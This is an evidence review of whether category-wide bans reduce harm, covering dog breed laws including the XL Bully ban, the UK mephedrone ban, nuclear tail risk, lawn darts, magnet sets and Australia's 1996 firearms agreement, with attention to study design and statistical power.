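A breed can be more dangerous than average and still cause so few injuries that banning it prevents hardly any. *Use of a number-needed-to-ban calculation* (Patronek, Slater and Marder, 2010) proposed measuring a ban's effect by the number of dogs a community would have to remove to prevent one injury.

The number needed to ban is adapted from medicine's number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit. In an example from Faunalytics' *New Study Explains Why Breed Specific Legislation Does Not Reduce Dog Bites* (2010), which argues against breed laws, 20 of every 100 untreated patients develop a symptom, but only 10 of every 100 treated patients do. Treating 100 people spares 10 of them, so the number needed to treat is 10. For dogs, let *r* be the chance that a banned dog would injure someone in a year,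 and *s* the chance for whatever dog replaces it. The number needed to ban is 1/(*r* − *s*). If the new dog is just as dangerous, banning more dogs won't reduce injuries.

According to the paper's results, as listed on the blog dogzombie (2010), a community would have to ban 5,128 dogs to prevent one emergency department visit in a year, 30,663 to prevent one reconstructive operation, and 109,495 to prevent one hospital admission. The last figure is usually rounded to 100,000 dogs for one serious bite. Britain had perhaps 10,000 pit bulls in 1991, so by the unrounded figure the ban would have prevented one admission every 11 years.

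But the answer depends on the injury rate used. Pit bulls made 111 serious attacks in London alone in the year before the Act. If the whole country had 10,000 of them, and owners replaced them with harmless dogs, removing about 90 would have prevented one serious attack a year. The two calculations use data from different countries and different definitions of "serious", and 10,000 is a rough figure. Still, their results differ more than a thousandfold, so neither should count for much in an argument about a particular ban. Patronek and colleagues accept that bite data are poor, and dogzombie treats the method more as a tool to use with local figures than as a finding.

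The measure's greater weakness is that it counts bites, not deaths. Faunalytics says that deaths are so rare that not even a whole state could ban enough dogs to be sure of preventing one. This is nearly right for an average dog. The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior's *Breed Specific Legislation Position Statement* (2019) puts fatal bites at about three a year for every 10 million dogs, or more than three million dogs per death. But campaigners for a ban think the dogs they want to ban are more dangerous than average. By Lawrence Newport's count, American Bullies killed five people in Britain in 2022. If there were 50,000 of them, removing 10,000 would have prevented one death that year. The population figure is only an illustration, and 2022 may have been an unusually bad year, but a calculation about bites cannot refute this argument.

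The figures also cover a single year. A dog that would have lived for ten years poses ten years of risk, so the number of dogs per injury prevented falls roughly tenfold over their lifetimes. Such figures can't determine how many harmless dogs a government may ban to save one person.

### Mephedrone and the wrong cause of death

An accident is evidence against a category only if the category caused it. People can get the cause wrong at first, as they did with the 2019 outbreak of lung illness among American vapers, or keep disputing it, as they have with the AI breach of July 2026. Britain announced a ban on mephedrone before the test results came back.

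Mephedrone is a synthetic stimulant with effects similar to those of amphetamine and ecstasy. Shops and websites sold it legally as "plant food". In March 2010 two teenagers from Scunthorpe, Louis Wainwright and Nicholas Smith, died, and the police and newspapers linked their deaths to the drug. On 29 March the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert body, recommended a ban, and the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, announced the ban minutes later. It took effect in April and covered mephedrone and other cathinone derivatives, a family of related chemicals (Home Office, 2010).

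Toxicologists then found no mephedrone in either teenager's blood, The Independent's *Mephedrone did not kill youths, tests reveal* reported. By then people had linked the drug to more than 20 deaths, but no post-mortem had confirmed that it caused any of them. The council's chairman, Leslie Iversen, denied that the two deaths had prompted its advice and said some false positives were to be expected with a new drug. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore replied that the government could have put mephedrone in a pending category while scientists collected evidence.

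The tests removed two cases from the count but did not show that the drug was safe. Straight Statistics' *Mephedrone and Russian roulette* says a national register received reports of 42 mephedrone-related deaths between July 2009 and June 2011. With about 470,000 users a year in England and Wales, the various counts imply a death rate between one in 80,000 users and one in 10,000. Iversen had compared taking such drugs to Russian roulette, where the chance of dying is one in six. Mephedrone was dangerous, though far less so than the scare implied, and the deaths behind the scare were the wrong evidence of that danger.

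Studies of whether the ban reduced mephedrone use are inconclusive. A Home Office review by Stephenson and Richardson (2014), in *New Psychoactive Substances in England*, found that the share of adults who had used the drug in the past year fell from 1.3% in 2010/11 to 0.5% two years later, then levelled off at 0.6%. The survey it drew on had no earlier figures, so nobody can tell whether use was already falling. According to the review, the law's effect cannot be separated from other causes. Among people aged 16 to 24, the decline was larger, from 4.4% to 0.5% by 2017. *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone* attributes this "possibly partly" to the ban.

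Many existing users kept taking mephedrone after the ban. Winstock, Mitcheson and Marsden (2010), in *Mephedrone*, surveyed 150 existing users two months after it was banned. According to a review by Wood and Dargan (2012), in *Mephedrone (4-methylmethcathinone)*, 63% were still taking the drug, and the share who bought it from street dealers had risen from 41% to 57%. The drug's price also rose, and its purity fell.

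Wood and Dargan also report fewer emergency visits, calls to the poisons service and deaths after the ban. They warn that doctors may have stopped phoning for advice once they knew the drug, and that weaker powder may have poisoned fewer people even if use did not fall. If the ban caused the powder to be weaker, that would still be a benefit of the ban. Deaths with known dates fell from 18 in the first three months of 2010 to eight in the rest of the year, but Straight Statistics points out that testing may have peaked with media interest and that inquests into later deaths may not have finished.

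Some of the improvement did not last or did not reach everyone. The number of people entering treatment who reported using mephedrone nearly doubled, from 839 in 2010/11 to 1,630 in 2012/13. According to a later review, *Mephedrone and Its Metabolites*, deaths in London and south-east England rose from 22 in 2014 to 34 in 2015, and about two thirds of those who died in 2015 were men who have sex with men.

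The biostatistician Sheila Bird suggested that the ban might have led to more deaths. In Straight Statistics' *Banned drug may have saved lives, not cost them*, she noted that cocaine-related deaths fell to 66 in the first half of 2009, 28% below the average for the same months of the previous two years. Army drug tests showed a similar fall in cocaine use among soldiers. If users had switched to mephedrone and it was less deadly, the ban could have pushed them back to cocaine. In Laurance (2010), *Mephedrone ban blamed for rise in cocaine deaths*, Iversen called this "purely speculative" and said that poor-quality cocaine might have driven the switch. Bird also thought it was too early for firm conclusions. Her figures cover the period before the ban, so they cannot show what happened to cocaine deaths after it.

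### When the past record is a poor guide

The updating formula estimates how often accidents happen, which is enough to judge a category's danger if the accidents are all about the same size. But some hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause much of the total harm. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage. Including it multiplies the average damage per accident by about 2.5, though it adds less than 1% to the number of accidents.

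Accidents can therefore become less frequent while the risk of the largest ones remains. Accidents costing over $20 million have become rarer per reactor since the 1970s, but Wheatley and colleagues still estimate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared 99 nuclear events with the industry's own safety analyses. Very costly accidents are vanishingly rare in those analyses, but actual losses follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss falls slowly as its size grows. The analyses therefore underestimate the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred. In a simple power law, a loss ten times as large might be a tenth as likely. Losses of $1 billion to $10 billion then contribute as much to the expected damage as losses of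 $100 million to $1 billion, and so do losses of $10 billion to $100 billion, even though a short record will usually contain no accidents that large.

This strengthens the case for precaution, but it does not by itself justify a ban. Bizet and Lévêque put the chance of a large radioactive release at between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million per reactor-year, and its cost at €180 billion. Even under the worst assumptions, the expected cost came to about €1.7 per megawatt-hour of electricity, or €7 with wider economic damage, which they considered small compared with the cost of building a new plant. Their method can handle very uncertain probabilities, but it requires an estimate of what the worst case would cost.

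Nobody can sensibly set that price for irreversible harm on a large enough scale, and a record of safe operation proves little. If an activity has run for *T* years without a disaster, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly risk of up to about 3/*T*. Thirty safe years cannot rule out a yearly risk of one in ten. Ruling out one in a million would take three million years, and nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. Evidence about such hazards has to come from tests, an understanding of how the technology works, and smaller failures. The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation, but American engineers used what they learned from it to improve their assessments of much worse accidents.

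## Whether dog breed bans reduced injuries

Governments have banned types of dog for more than thirty years, but researchers still disagree about whether the bans reduce injuries. They disagree mainly because hardly anyone records what kind of dog caused an injury.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments often ban breeds while the number of attacks is already changing. Police in England and Wales recorded 25,291 offences of a dog injuring a person or guide dog in 2022 and 30,539 in 2023, just before the XL Bully ban took full effect, according to the BBC's *Police record 21% rise in dog attacks in England and Wales*. When attacks are rising like this, the total can keep growing even if a ban prevents some of them. Policing also affects the count. In the BBC's *Dog attacks*, which covers an earlier rise of 34%, police said work by specialist officers had led to more reports.

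Official figures for England and Wales do not separate attacks or deaths by type of dog. The Office for National Statistics says death certificates rarely mention the breed. When someone does record a breed, they are often guessing from the dog's appearance.

The law also relies on appearance. Britain's Kennel Club does not recognise the XL Bully as a breed, so the government published a physical description of a large, muscular dog with a blocky head, at least 20 inches (51 cm) tall at the shoulder if male, with "a substantial number" of other features. In Countryfile's *Two years on*, the animal behaviourist Jo-Rosie Haffenden, who opposes breed bans, says a dog must meet about two thirds of the criteria. The authorities have judged even some pedigree Staffordshire bull terriers and cane corsos to be illegal. *The XL Bully Ban* (Walliss, Allen and Flynn, 2026) explains that the owner then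 has to prove them wrong, as with pit bulls.

Some owners registered dogs that may not be XL Bullies. In March 2026 a minister said that officials were developing a way for these owners to withdraw, according to Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs* (2026). Any count of XL Bullies therefore depends partly on who judged the dogs' breed.

Deaths are easier to count than bites, but they are so rare that chance can hide a large effect. Dogs killed an average of 3.3 people a year in England and Wales between 2001 and 2021, with no clear trend. Even if the true average were ten a year, about one year in 15 would have five deaths or fewer by chance, so a single year in which deaths halved would not prove that a ban had worked.

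### What the main studies found

The strongest evidence for a ban comes from the Canadian province of Manitoba. Winnipeg banned pit bull types in 1990, and 15 smaller places later passed bans of their own. Researchers counted every hospital admission for a dog bite in the province from 1984 to 2006, 838 in total. The rate was 3.47 per 100,000 person-years without a ban and 2.84 with one, which is 18% lower. (A person-year is one person living there for one year.)

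Part of that 18% difference may reflect the gap between city and country rather than the effect of bans. The "without a ban" figure includes places that never passed one, rural areas had higher rates than cities, and Winnipeg is by far the largest place with a ban. When the researchers looked only at places that passed bans, they found no statistically significant fall in the rate.

The researchers also compared Winnipeg with Brandon, the province's second city, which had no breed ban. Winnipeg's admission rate was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times afterwards, a relative fall of about 15%. Among people under 20, the ratio fell from 1.28 to 0.92, or about 28%. As a check, the researchers looked at rabies treatment. They expected a pit bull ban to have little effect on it, because people also receive it after minor bites and bites from other animals. It did not fall in Winnipeg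 relative to Brandon.

This is reasonable evidence that something reduced serious bites in Winnipeg. But with only two cities, any other change in one of them could look like an effect of the ban. The researchers also did not know how many pit bulls Winnipeg had lost, how strictly the city enforced the ban, or how many of the hospital admissions were for pit bull bites.

In Catalonia, Joan Villalbí and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog bites fell from about 1.8 to 1.1 per 100,000 people a year between 1997 and 2008, as the government tightened its rules on dangerous dogs. The study had no comparison region, so the fall could have had other causes. Spain licenses the owners of listed breeds instead of banning the dogs, so if the rules did cause the fall, it is better evidence for licensing than for a ban.

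Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of 13 breeds in 2010. Owners of pit bulls and tosas had to have their dogs put down, while owners of the other 11 breeds could keep theirs but had to muzzle and leash them in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) examined about 2,600 bites treated at the emergency department in Odense, the country's third-largest city, from 2002 to 2015.

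A simple count showed 15% fewer bites after the ban, but nearly all of the drop was in private places, where the muzzle rule did not apply. Nilson and colleagues then projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with the actual number of bites. Bites in private places were 7.5% below the projection (uncertainty range: 49% below to 56% above), and bites in public places were 22% above it (36% below to 105% above).

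Nilson and colleagues concluded that the law seemed to have no effect, but their data support only the weaker conclusion that the study could not detect one. Even a fall of a third would have been within both ranges. They roughly calculated that detecting a 10% fall would take 20 to 54 years of records.

Wyker and Gupta's much more precise Missouri study, *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (2024), compared 48 zip codes with breed laws to 94 without, using emergency visits from 2010 to 2015. They matched places by the share of boys aged 5 to 14, the share of rented homes and the level of dog ownership. The visit rate was 7.6% higher in places with breed laws, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 3% fewer visits to 20% more.

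If the towns were otherwise alike, this is good evidence against a large benefit. But the study has no figures from before the laws. Towns may pass breed laws because they have more bites than their neighbours, and a law that brought a high rate down to the average would then appear to have had no effect. Wyker and Gupta both work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes breed laws, though readers can check their method and numbers.

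Wyker and Gupta also cite studies from Spain, Ireland, Scotland and the Netherlands that found no reduction in serious bites. Some of these studies had little chance of detecting a reduction. The Scottish researchers observed bites at an emergency department for periods of only three months. The Spanish study covered five years and included minor bites. The Irish study followed hospital admissions from 1998 to 2013, when Ireland restricted listed breeds but did not ban them.

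Trembath, in *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, searched six databases and found only five studies that met her criteria. Three showed some effect and two showed none. She rated the evidence very low quality but thought breed laws might reduce hospital admissions. Her reading of the studies is fair, and it does not support the common claim that research has shown breed bans do not work.

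### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers chose their comparisons. A before-and-after study can detect a change in one place but cannot separate the ban's effect from other changes, which is why the 15% fall in Odense shrank once Nilson and colleagues allowed for the trend. Comparing Winnipeg with Brandon removes any trend the two cities shared, but not a change that affected only one of them. Comparing many towns over the same years, as in Missouri, reduces the influence of any one town but does not account for differences between towns that existed before the laws.

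The choice of injury matters at least as much. Suppose the banned dogs cause a share *q* of all injuries, and the dogs that replace them cause *k* times as many injuries as they did. A fully enforced ban then reduces injuries by

*q*(1 − *k*).

If the banned dogs cause 15% of bites, as Wyker and Gupta assume in one calculation, and their replacements are half as dangerous, total bites fall by 7.5%. The Odense study would almost certainly have missed a fall of that size. But if the banned dogs cause half of all deaths, replacing them with dogs half as deadly reduces deaths by 25%.

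This arithmetic supports Lawrence Newport's objection to counting bites. A total made up mostly of minor bites could hide a large fall in deaths and maulings. Patients at a Texas trauma centre who had been attacked by pit bulls had worse injuries and a higher risk of dying than those attacked by other dogs. The Winnipeg result also fits his objection, because hospital admissions fell relative to Brandon's while rabies treatment did not. But the Irish researchers also counted admissions and found no benefit, and no study has shown that a breed ban reduced deaths.

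### The XL Bully before the ban

The British government based its case for banning the XL Bully mainly on deaths. By Newport's count in Skeptic, the type killed two of the four people who died in dog attacks in the United Kingdom in 2021, five of ten in 2022 and five of nine in 2023. The Spectator quotes an earlier count by Newport that gives six for 2022. No official record of breeds exists to settle the difference, which is a tenth of that year's deaths.

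By Newport's count, dogs other than Bullies killed two people in 2021, five in 2022 and four in 2023, an average of 3.7 a year. The average for England and Wales over the previous two decades was 3.3. If Newport identified the Bullies correctly, they account for almost all of the recent increase. Chance is a poor explanation, because at the old average a year with ten deaths would happen less than once a century.

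The government estimated that there were 10,000 of these dogs, but owners went on to register more than 57,000. The low estimate made each dog look more than five times as dangerous as it was. Five deaths a year is one for every 2,000 dogs if there are 10,000 of them, but one for every 11,400 if there are 57,000. Even the lower rate is hundreds of times the American estimate for dogs in general, which is about three deaths a year for every 10 million dogs.

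### What the ban did to the dogs

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the XL Bully ban on 15 September 2023. Breeding, selling or giving away an XL Bully became illegal in England and Wales on 31 December, and owning one without a certificate became a crime on 1 February 2024. Scotland and Northern Ireland introduced similar rules later that year. To keep a dog, an owner had to pay £92.40, buy insurance, and have the dog microchipped and neutered. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* explains that the dog must wear a muzzle and a lead in public but not at home.

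Most XL Bully owners kept their dogs. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026), only 406 owners claimed compensation for having a dog put down. So in its first years the ban mainly required a large number of owners to muzzle and neuter their dogs.

Nineteen police forces in England and Wales seized 283 suspected banned dogs of all types in 2023, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Cost of kennelling seized dogs expected to reach £25m*, and 1,991 in the first eight months of 2024. That is about a sevenfold increase, though over eight months instead of twelve. The BBC compares the same 283 with 4,586 dogs seized across England and Wales from February to September 2024, which makes the increase look sixteenfold because the 2024 figure covers more forces.

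Counts of destroyed dogs are also hard to compare. The national police figure is 848 for February to September 2024, and the 19 forces alone reported 818. The Independent's *XL Bully ban will cost £25 million in vet and kennel fees* says owners had surrendered the 848 dogs and nobody had assessed whether they were dangerous. Vet Times reported that rescue centres put down 693 dogs for legal reasons in 2024, up from 201 in 2023. These counts may overlap, so adding them could count some dogs twice.

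The police also had to house the seized dogs. Kennels and vets cost them £4 million in 2018, and in early 2025 they expected the annual cost to reach £25 million by the end of April. The government contributed £9.5 million. The Animal Sentience Committee, which advises ministers on how policy affects animals, suggested in *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025) that the money might have done more for public safety elsewhere.

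### Deaths and attacks since the ban

Official figures appeared to show deaths falling from 15 in 2023 to eight by mid-November 2024, but those figures are based on the dates of inquests and death certificates. Deaths had hardly changed when counted by the date of the attack, according to David Martin, head of animal welfare at the veterinary company IVC Evidensia (Webb, 2024, *XL bully ban repeats past failures, says leading vet*).

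This probably also explains why the official total of 15 deaths for England and Wales is higher than Newport's count of nine deaths for the whole United Kingdom in the same year. Some of the 15 would have died in 2022. The ONS definition is also broader, because it covers people "bitten or struck" by a dog, which can include someone a dog knocked over. Another official figure, seven deaths in the year to March 2024, carries a warning that late registrations will raise it.

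Some of the deaths since the ban happened in homes, where the muzzle rule does not apply. Two dogs killed Esther Martin at her son-in-law's house in Essex two days after it became a crime to own the banned breed without a certificate.

Police records do not show a fall in attacks, but journalists obtained the figures through several separate requests. A later BBC count, reported by Countryfile, found 31,398 offences in 2023 and 32,568 in 2024, an increase of 4%. The *Daily Mirror* obtained figures of 16,040 for 2020 and 29,400 for 2025, according to LBC. The Independent's *Revealed* reports just over 23,000 attacks in the 12 months after the ban, slightly more than in the year before.

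The 10% difference between the BBC's 32,568 for 2024 and the *Mirror*'s 29,400 for 2025 can't be treated as a fall, because different police forces may have answered each request. Within the BBC's counts, growth slowed from 21% in 2023 to 4% in 2024. The ban may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may changes in how police recorded attacks. The *Independent* also notes that new guidance for prosecutors may have pushed the later figures up.

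Local records vary too. Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 968 offences in 2023, 1,219 in 2024 and 1,265 in 2025. Bedfordshire Police recorded 275 attacks in 2023 and 267 in 2024. The words "XL Bully" appeared in eight of the 2023 records and 12 of the 2024 records, about 4% overall. Officers often leave out the type of dog, and the ban may have made them more likely to mention it. But if the true share is close to 4%, removing every XL Bully would barely change the number of recorded attacks. Rising police figures therefore do not show that the ban failed to prevent deaths or the worst injuries.

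Hospital data cannot yet show whether the ownership ban reduced injuries either. England had almost 11,000 admissions for dog bites in 2023–24, but only the last two months of that year came after the ban.

The government has not published an evaluation of the ban's effect on injuries. When an MP asked in 2025 what assessment officials had made of the 1991 Act, the minister Daniel Zeichner replied that they were monitoring the XL Bully ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs* (2025). The Animal Sentience Committee described an "evidence void" underlying the law, and the UK government accepted in March 2026 that its evidence had been limited. Walliss and colleagues, who oppose the ban, studied its effects on owners and their exempted dogs, not on injuries.

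Officials have defended the ban without injury figures. Middlemiss (2025), the government's Chief Veterinary Officer, made its case in *A year on since the XL Bully ban* by citing the number of registrations and strong public support. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs* says the ban has "undoubtedly" reduced attacks but gives no numbers. Police chiefs also said a reduction could take several years to appear, which is more plausible because many of the registered dogs will live into the 2030s.

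A useful test may be possible sooner, because three years of deaths, counted by date of attack, should be enough to detect a fall from ten a year to five, and the third year ends in early 2027. Investigators would also have to identify the dogs reliably. The Animal Sentience Committee supports inquest-style investigations of serious bites, and regrets that investigators often fail to measure, photograph or take DNA from the dogs.

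### Rules for owners instead of breeds

Most opponents of breed bans want rules about how people keep dogs. Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, argues that the law should target irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation (Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns*). The usual model is Calgary, Canada, which licenses dogs of every breed, fines owners whose dogs misbehave and teaches the public about dog safety. Supporters credit this system with a long fall in reported bites, but this evidence comes from one city with no comparison group, and the same supporters reject evidence of this kind when it favours a ban.

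Two cities in Manitoba allow a more direct comparison. Winnipeg had a breed ban, while Brandon adopted a dangerous-dog law in 1994 that did not mention breeds. Hospital admissions for dog bites fell in Winnipeg relative to Brandon. This slightly favours the breed ban, but two cities are too few to settle the question.

Haffenden recommends Spain's licensing system, which she says requires owners of dogs above a certain weight to show they can handle them. The fall in injuries in Catalonia is the most encouraging result for this approach, but Spanish rules also single out certain breeds, so supporters of breed-specific rules can cite it too.

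Nilson and colleagues suggest compulsory neutering or education, partly because most of the bites in Odense happened in private places. Wyker and Gupta recommend focusing on parents and dog owners. They found that in Missouri, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of the population who were boys aged 5 to 9 was associated with 13.8% more emergency visits for dog bites. That is a good reason to teach families about dogs, but neither study tested whether such teaching prevents bites.

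Britain already has a law based on behaviour. The 1991 Act makes it an offence to let any dog run dangerously out of control. In 2014 Parliament extended the offence from public places to private property and raised the maximum sentence to 14 years if the dog kills someone. Recorded attacks still rose, perhaps partly because enforcement was weak. In the year to June 2024, prosecutors in England and Wales charged 772 people over dogs that injured someone in a public place, while police were recording more than 30,000 attacks a year in public and private places combined.

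## Whether bans on hazardous products and guns reduced deaths and injuries

Dogs are an awkward test of category-wide bans, because officials often can't tell which dogs a ban covers. If such bans work at all, they should work on pointed darts and semi-automatic rifles, because these are much easier to recognise and a coroner can usually tell whether one of them killed somebody.

### Lawn darts

Lawn darts was a garden game in which players threw metal-tipped plastic darts, each weighing about a pound (450 g), at rings on the grass. In April 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in Riverside, California. Her father, David Snow, had never been involved in government. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), he wanted a ban before families bought more darts for the summer.

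Before banning lawn darts, the United States restricted their sale. The Food and Drug Administration proposed an absolute ban in 1970 but compromised after a petition. Shops could sell the darts to adults as a game of skill, with warning labels, but not in toy departments. A later study by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) found that many sellers broke this rule. Even so, when it announced its vote for a ban, CPSC (1988) acknowledged that the most recent death had involved no breach of the rule. The agency's technical staff concluded that selling darts only to adults did not stop children from using them.

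Hospitals treated an estimated 6,100 lawn dart injuries between 1978 and 1986, or nearly 680 a year, and about half of the injured were under ten. Most of these injuries were far less serious than Michelle Snow's. The Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Commission Moves to Ban Lawn Darts by End of Year* reported that 150 to 200 darts had pierced a skull in a decade. The agency knew of three deaths, all of children.

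One of the three commissioners, Carol Dawson, voted against the ban. She said she would never buy such darts herself, but thought a ban was the most extreme sanction available and the agency had not exhausted the others. Her colleague Anne Graham replied that the agency had already had 18 years to see whether the milder rule worked. Congress passed its own ban in October 1988, and the agency's took effect on 19 December, 20 months after Michelle Snow's death.

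Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of injuries after 1988, so the usual claim that the lawn dart ban worked rests mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is strong, because lawn darts were the only source of these injuries, shops stopped selling them, and other garden games do not involve throwing spikes. Deaths would be a poor test because they were so rare. With three known deaths in about eighteen years, the chance of a decade without one would have been roughly one in five even without a ban.

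The ban left old lawn darts in people's garages. In May 1997, one pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Elkhart, Indiana, and CPSC (1997) again asked parents to destroy any they still had.

### Magnets, restricted twice

The evidence on small, powerful magnets is better, because the US government restricted them, lost in court and then restricted them again. From about 2009, companies sold sets of magnetic balls as desk toys for adults and teenagers. A typical set had 216 balls, each 5 mm wide, and cost less than $20. A child who swallows two or more can be badly hurt, because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the intestine and kill the tissue trapped between them. Doctors may mistake the early symptoms for a stomach virus.

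Of 596 patients treated for exposure to these magnets at 25 American children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019, 46% needed a procedure and nearly one in ten suffered a complication such as a perforated bowel. CPSC knows of seven deaths from swallowed magnets.

The agency proposed a rule in 2012 and issued it in October 2014. The rule limited any magnet small enough to swallow to a flux index of 50 or less. The index is the square of a magnet's strongest surface field multiplied by its cross-sectional area. The usual 5 mm ball has an index of 300 to 400, so the rule in effect banned the popular sets but left larger or weaker magnets on sale. It took effect in April 2015. A federal appeals court struck it down in November 2016, and a broader rule followed in October 2022.

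The text of the second rule, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), compares the years before, during and after the first one:

| Period | Legal position | Estimated emergency visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–13 | No rule, though CPSC proposed one in 2012 | 2,300 |
| 2014–16 | Rule issued, then in force for about 20 months | 1,300 |
| 2017–21 | No rule | 2,400 |

Visits fell by about 43% and then rose by about 85%. Estimated visits roughly doubled from 1,400 in 2016 to 2,900 in 2017. According to CPSC, national poison-centre records show the same fall and rise. A general trend cannot easily explain this pattern, because it would have had to change direction just as the court ruled.

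The evidence still has weaknesses. Hospitals did not identify the product in about three quarters of cases, so CPSC had to infer that most of those magnets came from the restricted products. The decline also began before the rule took effect, with estimated visits falling from 2,700 in 2012 to 2,000 in 2013, according to CPSC. A medical case report, *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, also dates the peak to 2012 and puts the decline after it at 13% a year. CPSC explains that companies start to comply when they expect a rule. The agency was also investigating and recalling magnet products throughout the period. The figures are therefore good evidence that taking the sets off the market reduced injuries, but they don't show how much of the reduction came from the rule and how much from the earlier pressure on companies.

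The court had faulted the agency for analysing injuries over too short a period, and doubted that it had shown the rule to be essential. In *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric*, the agency's chairman answered with figures from the years after the ruling. The ruling had therefore led to the evidence that the agency lacked, but also to more injuries. If the loss of the rule explains the whole difference between the last two periods, it caused about 5,500 extra emergency visits in five years.

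CPSC's comparison stops in 2021, so it cannot show whether the second rule worked. Until 2012 most sellers of magnet sets were ordinary shops, but nearly all later ones sold online, and many shipped from China or Hong Kong. A rule is hard to enforce against these sellers because they come and go so quickly. Of 69 online sellers that a contractor found in 2018, only nine were still selling magnet sets in 2020, while 29 new ones had appeared.

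### What Australia banned after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's state and federal governments agreed to the National Firearms Agreement. They banned semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with some exemptions for farmers and clay-target shooters.

Besides the ban, the agreement required anyone who wanted a gun to have a licence, a "genuine reason" for owning it, safety training and secure storage, and to wait 28 days for a permit for each purchase. People under a domestic violence order could not get a licence.

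The government also bought the banned guns at market value. By August 2001 it had collected 659,940, about a fifth of all the guns in the country by one estimate. *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away* (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews the research on what followed. It notes that in the state of Victoria nearly half of the guns handed in were small-calibre rifles and almost all the rest were shotguns. The share of Australian households with a gun fell from 15.3% in the late 1990s to 6.2% in 2004–05.

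### Mass shootings in Australia

The evidence on mass shootings is the most favourable to the ban. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings in which a gunman killed at least five people between 1979 and the 1996 agreement, and none in the two decades afterwards. In a later paper they estimated the odds of such a change happening by chance at one in 20,000.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If 13 shootings were scattered at random over the 39 years from January 1979 to February 2018, the chance that all of them fell in the first 17.5 years would be (17.5/39)¹³, or about one in 35,000. One shooting may inspire another, which makes long runs and long gaps more common than they would be in a random scatter, but luck is still a poor explanation.

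Something other than Australia's law could still have caused the change. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker point out that New Zealand, which did not copy Australia's ban, had four mass shootings from 1980 to early 1997 and then none up to 2009. Ramchand and Saunders answer that New Zealand had tightened its own gun law in 1992.

The same calculation for New Zealand gives about one chance in ten, so luck could easily explain its quiet years but not Australia's. New Zealand's quiet period ended in 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch.

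A shooting at Osmington, Western Australia, killed six members of one family in May 2018. Ramchand and Saunders overlook it when they say Australia had no mass shooting for 23 years, until a man killed four people in Darwin in 2019. Because of Osmington, supporters of the law often speak of mass *public* shootings. Still, no mass shooting in Australia between 1997 and 2019 involved a semi-automatic rifle, which is what a ban on those rifles should achieve.

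### Suicide and the argument over earlier trends

Far more Australians die by suicide with a gun than in mass shootings, so even a small percentage reduction in gun suicides could save more lives than preventing mass shootings. Researchers disagree about the effect on suicide mainly because gun suicides were already falling. The rate dropped from 3.55 per 100,000 people in 1979 to 2.14 in 1996, and then to 0.72 in 2013. If the earlier decline of about 3% a year had continued, the 2013 rate would have been about 1.28. The actual rate was 44% lower.

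Chapman and colleagues and several other teams found that gun suicides fell faster after 1996. But the trend in other suicides changed more, and at about the same time. In the first Chapman study, which ran to 2003, gun suicides had been falling 3.0% a year and then fell 7.4% a year. Suicides by other means, which had been rising 2.3% a year, began falling 4.1% a year. It isn't obvious how a gun law could have caused that second change. Australia also had a national strategy to prevent youth suicide, which could have reduced both kinds.

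A one-time buyback should mostly cause a sudden drop in deaths, because it removes the guns within about a year. Chapman and colleagues (2016) found a sudden 35% drop in gun suicides but no sudden change in total suicides, with an uncertainty range from 7% fewer to 8% more. Guns accounted for only about one suicide in six in 1996, so a 35% drop in gun suicides would have reduced the total by just under 6% even if nobody had switched to another method. That reduction is within the uncertainty range, so the data cannot show whether the law saved those lives or, as critics could argue, people used other methods.

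Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill avoided part of the problem by comparing Australian states. Gun suicides fell most in the states where people had handed in the most guns, which a national suicide strategy would not readily explain. The size of their estimate is harder to believe, because it implies that the buyback cut the gun suicide rate by about three quarters from its early-1990s average, while the actual fall was about half.

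To test Chapman's approach, another team applied it to the years before 1996 and found "effects" in several years between 1991 and 1994, when there was no national law to cause them. *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths* (Lee and Suardi, 2008) searched for sudden changes without specifying a date in advance, and found little evidence that the agreement had any effect. But such a search can easily miss a real change. In their 2010 version, the best estimate for a break in gun suicides was 1987, with a range from 1978 to 2001, which includes the whole buyback.

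Together, these studies make it likely that the agreement reduced gun suicides, though probably by less than the simplest comparisons suggest. Whether it reduced suicide overall is unknown.

### Homicide

The evidence on homicide is weaker. Gun homicides fell from 0.75 per 100,000 people in 1979 to 0.40 in 1996 and 0.15 in 2013, but most studies found no clear change in the trend after the agreement. There were few gun homicides, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Chapman and colleagues estimated an immediate fall of 23%, with a range from a 41% fall to no change.

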